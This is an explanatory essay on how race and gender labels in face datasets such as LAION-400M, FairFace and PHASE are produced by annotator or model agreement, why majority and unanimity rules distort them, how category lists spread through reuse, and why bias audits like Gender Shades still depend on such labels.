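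They kept a box only if all three models chose the category that the caption suggested. This happened for 33.5% of the "Black" candidates and 2.7% of the "Latino" ones. For training, they took 25,000 boxes per category and added 25,000 that all three models had labeled "unclear". They also collected 16,676 boxes on which the models disagreed with each other and with the caption, but left these out of the training.

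No person labelled any of the training images. The finished classifier labelled all 199,931,986 boxes, marking more than half of them "unclear" for race and ethnicity. On boxes the team had held back for testing, it matched the agreed label 97.2% of the time for gender and about 87.4% for race and ethnicity.

### Agreement beyond chance

The team also asked two people to label 648 images, and compared them with each other and with the classifier. They measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for the matches that two annotators would get by luck:

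κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two people each decide whether 100 faces are Latino. Each says yes to ten faces, but only five of those are the same. They agree on these five and on the 85 that both said no to, so observed agreement is 90%. If each had said yes to ten faces at random, they would have agreed on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%, on average. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44, which is much less impressive than 90%.

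On race and ethnicity, the two people agreed with each other at κ = 0.654, and the classifier agreed with them at 0.638 on average. If the eight labels (including "unclear") were equally common, these would be raw agreement of about 70% and 68%. The test set did have equal numbers of each label, so the classifier's 87.4% accuracy on it converts to a kappa of (0.874 − 0.125)/(1 − 0.125), or 0.86. The classifier agreed much better with the models' unanimous labels than with people. One likely reason is that models and people judge faces differently. Another is that the test set included only boxes that the models had labeled unanimously, while the 648 images weren't filtered this way.

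The best argument for the pipeline is that the classifier agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other (0.638 versus 0.654). The check went better still for gender, because the people and the classifier never confused male with female and disagreed only about which boxes were "unclear" or "mixed".

Different annotators make different mistakes, which partly cancel out over a large dataset, but a single classifier that replaces them can repeat the same bias 200 million times. In the test, the classifier labelled White people "unclear" more often than it did others, so Girrbach and colleagues think the collection contains an even larger share of White people than their figures show.

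They also tried the gender classifier on FACET, a dataset with human labels, and it matched those labels 90% of the time. Several other models matched them about as often. After looking at examples, the team concluded that roughly 10% of the human labels were probably wrong. They may well be right, but researchers normally use human labels to judge models, and here the team used agreement among models as evidence against the labels.

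### Changing the list until people agree

Kappa measures reliability, not validity, so two annotators who had learned the same stereotype could score 1. It also depends on how finely the list divides people. Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023), in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, had three online workers label each person in a set of web pictures, and called the result PHASE. The table shows how well the workers agreed on the 26,514 people in the training part. (Fleiss' kappa extends the same idea to more than two annotators.)

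| Attribute | Options, besides "unsure" | All three agreed | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 92.5% | 0.89 |
| Ethnicity | 8 | 50.9% | 0.41 |
| Age | 5 | 48.8% | 0.44 |
| Skin tone | 6 | 27.1% | 0.24 |
| Skin tone, lighter or darker | 2 | 80.0% | 0.59 |

The last two rows use the same answers, but kappa rose from 0.24 to 0.59 when the team merged six skin types into two. In *Fairness is in the details*, Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025) also merged two neighbouring skin types that their three annotators could rarely agree on. Merging is a reasonable response to a scale that is too fine for the people using it. But someone who receives only the merged column sees good agreement and can't tell that a finer version failed.

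Using a single annotator removes the disagreement altogether. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) describes a dataset of the same name, in which one expert labelled the skin tone of all 3,564 people on a ten-point scale "to ensure consistency". Other annotators labelled a subset as a check, and they chose exactly the same tone only 38.8% of the time. The reliability coefficient for that subset was still 0.939, because it counts near misses as partial agreement. The labels are therefore more reliable for comparing light skin with dark than for identifying someone's exact tone.

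### What a unanimity rule removes

Invented numbers make the effect of keeping only the agreed cases easier to see. Three people independently sort 100 faces into two categories. Sixty faces are clear, and each person gets them right 95% of the time. The other 40 are ambiguous, and each person picks either category with equal probability.

Suppose three annotators independently give each of 100 faces one of two labels. For the 60 clear faces, each annotator chooses the more likely label 95% of the time. For the 40 ambiguous faces, each annotator is equally likely to choose either label. All three agree on a clear face with probability 0.95³ + 0.05³, or about 0.86, so a rule that keeps only faces with unanimous labels keeps about 51 clear faces. They agree on an ambiguous face with probability 0.5³ + 0.5³, or 0.25, so the rule keeps about 10 of those. The ambiguous share of the dataset therefore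 falls from 40% to about 16%.

Majority vote keeps all 100 faces, because with three votes and two categories somebody always wins. Now suppose a developer tests a classifier that is exactly as good as the three people:

| Rule | Faces kept | Ambiguous share | Classifier's measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100 | 40% | 77% |
| Unanimity | 61 | 16% | 88% |

The classifier is the same in both rows, but it scores 11 points higher under unanimity because that rule removes most of the hard faces. The similarity between this 88% and the 87.4% for LAION-400M is a coincidence. The ten ambiguous faces that remain got unanimous labels by luck, and those labels look as certain as the ones on clear faces.

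This example assumes that the labellers are independent. If they all copied one another, they would agree on every face, so the rule would remove nothing and the labels would look perfectly reliable. Girrbach and colleagues chose models with different language components and training data to reduce this risk. It's hard to know how far they succeeded, because models trained on web data may learn the same stereotypes.

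In the real pipeline, the rule rejected a much larger share of candidates in some categories than in others. The classifier found 91% of the boxes whose agreed label was Latino, one of its best results. Yet the two human checkers often disagreed about Latino faces, which they confused with White and Middle Eastern ones. The simplest explanation is that the 2.7% of "Latino" candidates that survived were those who matched the appearance all three models associated with Latino people. The rejected 97.3% can't all have been ambiguous, since a caption mentioning Brazil may belong to a picture of a German tourist. But a test on the surviving candidates is weak evidence of how the classifier performs on Latino people in general.

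### Majority vote and the people it outvotes

*Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, counts 48 that settled disagreements between annotators by simple majority, 27 that brought in extra annotators, 8 that held meetings, and 9 that threw out disputed items.

FairFace, one of the face collections that Khan and Fu compared, combined several of these methods. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) showed each face to three workers and treated an answer as ground truth if at least two of them gave it. If all three answers differed, three new workers labelled the image, and if they also failed to agree, the team discarded it. They then trained a model on the labels, ran it on the same images, and rechecked by hand the labels that differed from its predictions. This probably caught many slips, but a mistake that appeared in both the workers' labels and the model's predictions would not have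 been rechecked.

Majority vote is very good at removing slips. In the invented example, each person mislabels 5% of the clear faces, but the majority mislabels only 0.7%. It doesn't help with the ambiguous faces, because each vote is a coin toss. The finished column doesn't show which labels belong to clear faces and which to ambiguous ones. In PHASE, at least two workers agreed on ethnicity for 90.1% of the people, and all three agreed for 50.9%, so one worker disagreed with about 44% of the majority labels.

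*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on annotation and argues that majority vote silences minorities, especially on questions such as whether a remark is toxic. The arithmetic supports this when a minority consistently sees something that others miss. Suppose 20% of annotators recognise a remark as a threat and the rest don't. A majority of three randomly chosen annotators will label it a threat about 10% of the time. Hiring more annotators makes this worse, and with 11 the figure falls to about 1%.

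Whether it is a mistake to reduce annotators' disagreement to a single label depends on what the label is for. *Web(er) of Hate* distinguishes prescriptive guidelines, which tell annotators how to apply one definition, from descriptive ones, which ask for their own judgement. A single label suits prescriptive guidelines, because a company that has defined "threat" can reasonably say that an annotator misapplied the definition. A curator who uses descriptive guidelines wants to measure people's different judgements, and a single label discards those differences.

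### What the documentation leaves out

To judge any of this, a reader has to know which rule the curators used. In *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) checked how often the creators of face databases explained their rule. They collected 277 papers on face analysis from 2014 to 2019 and examined the documentation of 92 image databases mentioned in them.

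Thirty-four of the databases had no information about race or gender, and 25 gave only overall figures, such as the percentage of women. The other 33 labelled individual images. All 33 labelled gender and 15 also labelled race:

| | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Databases with labels on individual images | 15 | 33 |
| Creators described how annotators chose the labels | 6 | 4 |
| Creators also gave a source for their categories | 3 | 2 |

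Creators of face databases who didn't document how they labelled race and gender often described lighting and camera angles at length. Scheuerman and colleagues think these creators saw race and gender as obvious. That may be true of many, but some databases existed only to match faces to names, and their creators may have seen the labels as an extra. Missing documentation also doesn't prove that the labelling was careless.

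The few descriptions of how disagreements were resolved show how much discretion was involved. In MORPH, which uses photographs from public records, 33 people had a recorded race that differed from one picture to another. The team gave some of them the race recorded in at least half of their pictures, and decided others by looking at the photographs until they broadly agreed. They labelled those who still seemed hard to place, including people of mixed race, as "Other". PubFig, a collection of photographs of public figures, kept only labels on which three workers agreed, but the categories included "male" and "attractive woman" and had no "female".

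### Perceived by whom?

Curators often defend labels like these as records only of *perceived* race or gender, the category that someone assigns from a person's appearance. Girrbach and colleagues say that their labels are not claims about how anyone identifies, and release the labels only on request, for research on bias. Garcia and colleagues told their annotators and future users that PHASE records perceptions.

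For many purposes, appearance is the right thing to record, because discrimination is often based on it, as in Andrea's case. An image generator that draws criminals with dark skin learned to do so from how people look in pictures, so a researcher tracing the problem needs labels for appearance.

Labels based on perception depend on who or what assigns them. According to *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025), annotation companies give workers a fixed list of races, and the workers' own backgrounds influence how they apply it. In *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025) argue that workers' perspectives enter the data even though clients expect objectivity. Of the 84 workers behind PHASE, 73.8% were American and only 14.3% had one of the three darker skin types. Garcia and colleagues suspect that these shared backgrounds raised agreement on ethnicity, and they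 published the workers' anonymised details so that others could investigate. For LAION-400M, three models and a classifier assigned the labels, and two people checked 648 of the images.

If labels are meant to record perceived race, the case for majority vote is also weaker. If two workers see a man as Latino and a third sees him as White, the label "perceived as Latino" leaves out part of how people perceive him. Some of the employers he meets will presumably see him as White too. A curator who keeps only the majority label discards the split vote, which is the better record of perception.

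Papers also tend to drop the word "perceived". Girrbach and colleagues are more careful than most, and warn that their method could reify temporary human biases as "a seemingly objective ground truth". Yet they also write that about 42% of their boxes "depict men". Kärkkäinen and Joo never used the qualifier for race, and described their workers as annotating "physical race".

*Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026) used two models, DeepFace and one trained on FairFace, to study 79,902 faces from a larger web collection. It reports that "White individuals" and "males" are overrepresented, which is ordinary shorthand for faces the models classified that way. Both models support this general conclusion, but the exact numbers are much less certain. The reported margin of error is about half a percentage point, but it covers only the chance involved in which faces were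 sampled. The male share was 57% to 61% according to the FairFace model and above 70% according to DeepFace. That gap is at least 9 percentage points, or at least 18 times the margin of error.

### Keeping every vote

A curator can store all the votes instead of choosing a winner. A face with two votes for Latino and one for White then has the label "67% Latino, 33% White", and developers can train a model to predict those shares. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes shared research tasks that score such predictions, for example with the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. A model that predicts 60% Latino and 40% White is off by about 0.07 on each, so its distance is about 0.13. A model that is certain the person is Latino has a distance of about 0.67, although both models would count as correct if they were scored against the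 majority label.

The votes also help identify the hard cases. Of the 100 faces in the example, about 39 get a split vote, and 30 of those are ambiguous. So a face with a split vote has a 78% chance of being ambiguous, compared with 16% for a face with a unanimous vote.

Three votes give a poor estimate of how people in general would see a particular face. If opinion is evenly divided, estimating the split to within ten percentage points (with 95% confidence) takes about 96 votes. For the 35,347 people in PHASE, that would be 3.4 million votes for each attribute. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) collected only 40 labels per image, five for each attribute, and called the total "rather formidable". Its workers supplied 10 to 20 labels a second. At that rate, 3.4 million votes would take only two to four days, but someone would have to pay for them. For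 200 million boxes, the total would be about 19 billion votes. A researcher who only wants averages over a whole dataset needs far fewer votes per face.

Even a precise distribution of labels doesn't show why annotators disagreed. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) gives three general sources of disagreement: badly designed or careless annotation, ambiguous material, and annotators with different perspectives. A two-to-one vote looks the same in each case. Collecting more votes can help a little, because random slips matter less as votes accumulate. *What Majority Labels Hide* cites a study in which annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their disagreement persisted as researchers collected more ratings, so noise alone couldn't explain it.

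The distribution also depends on who the annotators are. Munir and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing the make-up of a simulated jury of annotators altered 14% of toxicity decisions. They also report that many AI teams resist using more varied annotators because they fear subjective labels will make their results harder to reproduce.

Once a curator has paid for several votes per image, publishing each vote costs almost nothing more. Garcia and colleagues released PHASE in two versions. One gives each person a single label, decided by majority vote, or "disagreement" where all three workers differed. The other includes every worker's answer, so a researcher who doubts a label can check how close the vote was.

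## How labels are reused and act back on what they describe

Once a dataset is public, anyone can copy its labels or the list of categories behind them. Copying changes only other datasets. When people act on labels, as when a school places pupils by their test scores, they can also change the people the labels describe. Evidence that researchers copy categories doesn't show that the categories change anyone, so the two processes need separate treatment.

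### One list, from 2019 to 2026

Kärkkäinen and Joo drew up seven racial categories for FairFace in 2019. Garcia and colleagues adopted them for PHASE, and Girrbach and colleagues used them for their labels on LAION-400M.

Two other audits rely on FairFace. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (Azizi, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) tested SteerViT, a model that highlights the part of a picture that a user's words describe. *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked for stereotypes in the output of eight image generators, and trained a model on FairFace to judge who was in the pictures.

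| Project | Name of the attribute | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | Race | White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern, Latino |
| PHASE | Ethnicity | The same seven, plus "other" and "unsure" |
| LAION-400M labels | Race/ethnicity | The same seven, with "Indian" renamed "South Asian", plus "unclear" |
| SteerViT audit | Perceived race | The same seven, for the FairFace photographs |
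| Image generator audit | Race | White, Black, East Asian, South Asian |

Kärkkäinen and Joo started their list of races from the US census categories, then separated groups that they thought looked "clearly distinct". They counted Latino as a race because they believed people could judge it from a face, though they acknowledged that others often treat it as an ethnicity. They dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found very few examples. They warned that race is "not a discrete concept" and needs a clear definition before anyone collects data.

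Earlier work had defined race by physical traits and ethnicity by culture, but PHASE put the same groups under "ethnicity". A footnote in the PHASE paper calls such categories a "rough and non-inclusive approximation". The main text presents them much more confidently, describing demographic attributes as "intrinsic" to people and hard to change.

Girrbach and colleagues call it "inherently inconsistent" to combine race with ethnicity or cultural context, but do so anyway "to align with prior work". Using the same list of labels lets researchers compare datasets. In PHASE, for instance, 62.5% of people have the label White. In LAION-400M, about 28% of all boxes have that label, as do well over half of the boxes with any racial label.

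The problem is easiest to see with the groups the labels leave out. FairFace excluded Native Americans and Pacific Islanders for lack of photographs, but LAION-400M has about 200 million boxes. If one in a thousand showed someone from these groups, that would be 200,000 boxes, nearly twice the number of faces in FairFace. Nobody can tell from the labels whether that many do. Girrbach and colleagues found that captions with crime-related words accompany pictures of Black and Middle Eastern people unusually often, but they couldn't run the same check for Native Americans.

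Researchers sometimes change a list of categories or add caveats when they reuse it. Azizi and colleagues describe FairFace's groups as "perceived" race, a qualifier that FairFace lacked. Luo and colleagues excluded the Latino category, which FairFace had included, because its members vary in appearance, so a model could identify them only by relying on stereotypes. Their judge still learned to recognise the remaining groups from FairFace's labels.

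Some inherited categories are decades old. The textbook chapter *Datasets* describes the Adult dataset, which contains records of nearly 50,000 Americans from 1994 census data. Researchers usually use it to predict who earns more than $50,000. It is still used in fairness research, largely because few public datasets include both race and gender. One of its five racial categories is "Asian-Pac-Islander", a group that the US government split in 1997.

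Almost all the Black people in the data earn less than $50,000, so a model can usually be right about them by predicting a low income. A standard model is 91% accurate for Black people and 85% accurate overall, whereas models more often do worse for disadvantaged groups. Someone who tested only accuracy might conclude that the model treated Black people well.

Withdrawing a dataset doesn't necessarily end its use. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) describes one that was taken offline in June 2019 after press criticism. People could still download it the following year, along with datasets derived from it.

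### How concentrated reuse is

A few popular datasets can spread their categories widely. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured this concentration across 133 machine learning tasks, such as face recognition, using 26,691 papers. For each task they calculated a *Gini coefficient*, which economists use to measure inequality:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of times researchers used dataset i, n is the number of datasets, and x̄ is the average number of uses. Koch and colleagues multiplied the result by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. The coefficient is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally and 1 if they all use the same one. If one dataset has 70 uses and three others have 10 each, the coefficient is 0.6.

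That was also the median across tasks in 2020. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated a rise of 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, though the trend was weaker in language processing. Twelve institutions had introduced the datasets that accounted for more than half of all uses.

Researchers also borrowed datasets from other tasks. The median share of papers doing so was about 72% in computer vision and 27% in language processing. Borrowing can be reasonable, and Koch and colleagues point out that a field needs some shared datasets to compare results. But a dataset's labels may suit one task better than another.

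This is only indirect evidence about category lists. Such a survey counts testing software on FairFace as reuse, but not PHASE copying FairFace's list onto new photographs. The figures also stop in 2020.

More recent studies still find concentration, but they measure it differently. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, estimated institutions' influence from their benchmarks' citations and popularity on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and found a Gini coefficient of 0.89. Koch and colleagues' figure for institutions was over 0.80, but they counted uses, so the two numbers don't show a rise. In research on recommender systems, *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) found 270 datasets in 517 papers, a few of which dominated.

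Popular datasets do fall out of use. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) finds that use of ImageNet, an image collection, peaked in 2022. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines reports on 117 language models released between 2025 and April 2026. The reports gave scores for 61 models on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, but for only 10 on GSM8K, an older set of school mathematics problems.

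A list of races may outlast the dataset it came from. Researchers have a reason to replace a benchmark when the best models have mastered it, but they face no similar pressure to replace a list of races, because a list doesn't become too easy.

### Labels that people respond to

Copying FairFace's list doesn't change anyone in the photographs, but the philosopher Ian Hacking was interested in classifications that do change people. In *Making Up People*, published in the London Review of Books, he argues that we treat groups such as the poor or the obese as definite classes with definite properties. But they are "moving targets", because studying people changes them, so that they are no longer quite the same kind of people, which he calls the *looping effect*. He thinks a science sometimes even creates a kind of person that in a sense did not exist before.

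Tsou (2025) gives depression as an example of a label that can change how the people it describes behave, unlike physicists' descriptions of electrons. People with the diagnosis may behave as they think depressed people do, perhaps by expressing their depression as guilt. Psychiatrists may then have to revise their description of depression to match the changed behavior.

Hacking claimed that looping makes such classifications inherently unstable, but Tsou disputes this. A condition could have a biological cause that stays the same while people express it differently, so looping doesn't prove that a category is purely conventional. Looping may also occur when a category is stable, since people may come to fit a label better over time.

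Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), pay more attention to institutions. They argue that people rarely notice a classification while it works smoothly, because it is part of ordinary forms and procedures. One of their main examples is South Africa under apartheid, where a person's official race determined where they could live and whom they could marry. They use *torque* to mean the strain on people whose lives don't fit their assigned category.

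The South African labels changed people's lives even if they rejected the labels. A loop can therefore work through the decisions of officials, employers or teachers, without anyone believing the label or seeing themselves differently.

### When a test helps to create what it predicts

According to Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that IQ tests can become a "self-fulfilling prophecy" if schools use them to decide which pupils get more resources. For much of the 20th century, Britain used intelligence tests to sort children into longer, more academic schooling or shorter, less academic schooling. If the academic schools taught more, their pupils would do better on later tests partly because of the teaching. Someone who saw only the test scores might attribute the whole difference to intelligence.

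Suppose a town assigns children to two kinds of school by tossing a coin, and the better school raises later IQ scores by 6 points. With the usual standard deviation of 15 within each school, the coin toss will correlate with later IQ at 3/√(15² + 3²), or about 0.2, even though it measured nothing about the children. A real test used to place children presumably measures something about them, but its correlation with their later scores can also include the effect of the school they were placed in.

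The later scores can be accurate, since children from the better school have become better at the test. But the school helped create that difference, so it is a mistake to think the original label detected it.

There is good evidence that schooling can raise IQ scores. In a 2018 meta-analysis of more than 600,000 people, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated that each extra year of education adds roughly 1 to 5 IQ points. But streaming usually changes what pupils learn, and with whom, more than how long they stay at school.

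A better test compares pupils just above and below a cut-off. Their scores are nearly the same, so any large difference that appears later probably comes from their placement. David Card and Laura Giuliano (2016) did this in an American school district that put high-scoring pupils into separate classes. The benefits were concentrated among Black and Hispanic pupils, who gained about half a standard deviation in reading and mathematics, equivalent to 7 or 8 points on an IQ-like scale.

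Other studies have found much smaller effects. Atila Abdulkadiroğlu, Joshua Angrist and Parag Pathak (2014) compared applicants near the cut-offs for selective schools in Boston and New York, and found that admission had little effect on test scores. In a Kenyan experiment, Esther Duflo, Pascaline Dupas and Michael Kremer (2011) found that pupils near the middle did about equally well in the higher and lower classes. But those classes had similar resources, so the experiment didn't test the unequal treatment that Anderson's argument depends on.

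These studies show that placement can create differences but doesn't always. They used school achievement or admissions tests, not IQ tests. Placement also can't explain differences that existed before anyone sorted the children.

Teachers' expectations are another possible cause. In a 1968 study, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers that certain pupils, chosen at random, were likely to improve sharply. They reported that some of these pupils' IQ scores then rose more than their classmates'. In a 2005 review, Lee Jussim and Kent Harber concluded that such effects occur but are usually small, and tend to fade more than accumulate. They left open the possibility that the effects are larger for pupils from stigmatised groups.

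The evidence has weakened considerably for *stereotype threat*, the idea that people do worse on a test when they fear confirming a negative stereotype about their group. In 1995 Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson reported that Black students at Stanford did worse on a difficult verbal test when experimenters presented it as a measure of ability. Hundreds of studies followed, many of them small.

Paulette Flore, Joris Mulder and Jelte Wicherts (2018) ran a preregistered study of more than 2,000 Dutch secondary school students and found no effect of stereotype threat on girls' mathematics scores. A 2019 meta-analysis by Oren Shewach, Paul Sackett and Sander Quint concluded that the effect is negligible to small in conditions resembling real, high-stakes tests. The Dutch study doesn't directly test the claim about Black Americans, but stereotype threat is no longer a good basis for explaining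 large gaps in test scores. Anderson's point about resources doesn't depend on stereotype threat.

### Benchmarks that favour their own winners

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li think something similar happens to AI systems. If one type of model does badly on popular benchmarks, researchers and funders may lose interest in it. Fewer people then improve it or write software for it, so it does badly on the next benchmark too. This is *path dependence*, in which earlier choices make alternatives harder to pursue.

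The available hardware can reinforce the effect. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li cite the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who found several cases where a research idea won because it suited existing machines and software, not because it was better. They point out that neural networks have received far more investment than Bayesian models, which represent uncertainty with explicit probabilities. Nobody knows how well Bayesian models would perform with the same resources.

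This loop works through the developers, who change the models in response to the scores. As with the pupils, the improvement is real. A neural network that gains from years of extra work is better at the task, but its high score doesn't show that the neglected alternatives were bound to be worse.

Neural networks might also have won because they were the better idea. Their dominance is consistent with both explanations, and the field's history can't be rerun with different benchmarks to separate them. Cebrian and colleagues simulated a population of researchers choosing benchmarks. Influence became less concentrated when more new benchmarks appeared, while stronger penalties for over-fitting to a benchmark had little effect. This shows how the loop could weaken under the simulation's assumptions, but not how strong it is in real research.

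### What the 60–70% result measures

Girrbach and colleagues offer more direct evidence that models learn patterns from the datasets they are trained on. They searched LAION-400M captions for thousands of words that name kinds of people, such as "sailor". For each word, they took the matching pictures that showed only men or only women and calculated the share that showed women.

Next they measured the same associations in CLIP, a type of model that scores how well words match a picture:

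bias for a word = (average match with pictures of women − average match with pictures of men) / standard deviation of the matches

They asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of each kind of person and calculated the share that showed women. They then tested how well a straight line could predict a model's bias for each word from the dataset's imbalance for that word.

For one CLIP model, Girrbach and colleagues found an *R²* (the share of the variation between words that the line accounts for) of 0.57 to 0.71, depending on which photographs they used to test it. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, it was 0.64 and 0.63. They summarise this as predicting 60–70% of gender bias. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few of the relevant captions accompanied pictures of people who weren't White.

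The figure doesn't mean that fixing the dataset would remove 60–70% of the bias. If a model exactly doubled every imbalance in its data, a line would still predict its bias perfectly, and *R²* would be 1. Azizi and colleagues found substantial amplification in SteerViT. In its training captions, gender-neutral words such as "person" referred to a man 63% of the time. When shown two men and two women and asked for "the person", the model selected a man 84.6% of the time.

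A good fit also doesn't identify the exact source of a bias. The two versions of Stable Diffusion learned from parts of the larger LAION-5B, yet LAION-400M predicted their bias about as well as it predicted CLIP's, probably because both collections contain similar associations from the web. The result is strong evidence that models learn such associations, but weaker evidence of what any one dataset contributed.

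Some associations also appear without a direct match in the training captions. Azizi and colleagues found that crime words made SteerViT select Black people more often than occupation words did, by 9.2 percentage points on one set of synthetic pictures and 2.6 points on real photographs from PHASE. "Criminal" and "thief" never occur in the captions used to train its steering, so counting how often those words accompany Black people there would have missed the effect. The team traced it mainly to the last two layers that connect the user's words to the image.

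The 60–70% result also doesn't show that recording gender as two values caused the bias. CLIP and Stable Diffusion learned from pictures and captions, and Girrbach and colleagues added the "male" and "female" labels afterwards for their audit. The captions may well contain people's assumptions about gender, but they don't include the audit's labels.

This could change if developers use the new labels to choose training data for future models. Girrbach and colleagues suggest using them to rebalance datasets. Selecting equal numbers of pictures labelled "male" and "female" might reduce some stereotypes. But if developers discarded every picture labelled "unclear", the next model would be trained on fewer pictures of people whose gender the classifier couldn't identify, so the labelling itself would have affected the model.

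## What dataset builders can do, and why they often still need the categories

A curator worried about reification could delete the race and gender columns. The categories would lose some of their authority, but nobody could then use the dataset to check whether a system treats those groups differently. Obermeyer and colleagues studied health-care software that did not use race. Without the hospital's records of patients' race, they could not have shown that the software underestimated Black patients' needs.

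### Gender Shades

In the best-known audit of this sort, *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial products that guess gender from faces, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Lighter-skinned faces made up about 80% and 86% of two existing test collections, so they built a new one from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They picked these countries because their parliaments had many women and the countries together covered both ends of the range of skin tones.

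A dermatologist gave each politician one of six Fitzpatrick skin types, which Buolamwini and Gebru merged into "lighter" and "darker". They labelled everyone male or female, using names, titles and appearance. The products misclassified these shares of each group:

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
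| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Microsoft could have truthfully advertised 93.7% accuracy for software that got one in five darker-skinned women wrong.

Differences in photo quality could have skewed the comparison. About 97% of the darker-skinned politicians came from the African parliaments and 87% of the lighter-skinned ones from the European parliaments, whose photographs tended to be sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the test on South Africa alone, where 346 darker-skinned and 91 lighter-skinned politicians had photographs of similar quality. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and none of the other South African politicians.

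Even this doesn't show that skin colour caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that skin type might correlate with face shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were rare in the training data. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) investigated this using a similar collection of politicians' photographs. According to *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020), changing only the skin tone in each photograph hardly changed a classifier's answers. That classifier was open-source, so the commercial products may have behaved differently. The label "darker-skinned" was still useful for finding the people the software failed, even though skin colour may be a poor explanation of the errors.

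Buolamwini and Gebru called the two-value view of gender "reductionist" and noted that none of the companies explained whether its product was meant to detect sex or gender identity. They used two values because the products did. They found a real disparity with these crude categories, but they couldn't find out how the software treated non-binary people because the labels didn't identify them.

### Whether to collect the labels at all

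Governments increasingly expect developers to look for bias, as the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (2024) notes, but the people who do this work often lack the data. Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020), in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, interviewed 38 practitioners, mostly at technology companies, and almost all called access to demographic data a significant barrier. Companies that gathered their own data usually had gender and age, but few outside hiring, health care and finance had race. Government agencies also struggle. When an executive order required American agencies to assess whether their programmes were equitable, 21 of 25 reported substantial problems with data, according to Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *The Privacy-Bias Trade-Off*.

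One interviewee described a model that predicted worse outcomes from sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, for patients who spoke English as a second language. Staff found that part of the problem was a lack of material about sepsis in Spanish. They might never have noticed this if someone had deleted the language column in the name of fairness. It also helped that the column recorded language, which pointed to something staff could fix, rather than "Hispanic", which might have led them to look for something different about the patients.

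Most objections to collecting demographic data concern what happens to it later. Andrus and Villeneuve, in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, describe PATTERN, a tool the US government developed in 2019 to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending from demographic and criminal records. In March 2020 the government told prison officials to use it in deciding whom to move to home confinement during the pandemic, though nobody had designed it for that. For people without immigration papers, a revealing record can lead to deportation. A company may also find bias and do nothing about it. Some practitioners described lawyers who worried that evidence of bias would be used in a lawsuit. Andrus and colleagues conclude that just making collection easier would be the wrong next step.

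Some critics go further and think that certain labels should never exist. A photograph of a face doesn't reveal sexual orientation, so a curator who wanted to label it would have to invent visible signs of being gay. Andrus and Villeneuve report a proposal to ask queer people how a product treats them instead of trying to label them more accurately. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences* discusses software that helps courts decide whom to hold before trial. It argues that if it's wrong to detain people on the basis of statistical correlations, collecting race data to make the detention "fair" distracts from the main objection.

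Refusing to collect the data also has drawbacks. One of the practitioners, who worked in finance, said that regulators don't enforce the rule against discrimination based on sexual orientation because they know the data are hard to get. The case for refusing is strong when somebody would have to guess the label, or when a leak could put people in danger. It is much weaker when people volunteer the information for a bias check that they understand.

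### Define the column, then test it

The easiest remedy is a written definition of the column, with a measurement model. Zhao and colleagues recommend this for every contested term. They illustrate it with Segment Anything, a collection of 11 million images whose creators advertised its geographical diversity. Software guessed each image's country by finding place names in the caption. Writing this method down didn't make the guesses more accurate, but it let outsiders such as Zhao and colleagues see that they could go wrong, because "Georgia" is both a country and an American state.

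They also recommend testing the column's reliability and validity. For a column of perceived race, the checks might look like this:

| Check | What the curator does | What a good result still leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | Several people label each face independently | They may share a stereotype |
| Test–retest | Repeat the labelling, or the whole collection, later | The same mistake may recur |
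| Convergent validity | Train a model on this dataset and test it on another with the same categories | Both datasets may have the same flaw |
| Discriminant validity | Check that the label doesn't change with the lighting | It may still depend on hairstyle or clothes |

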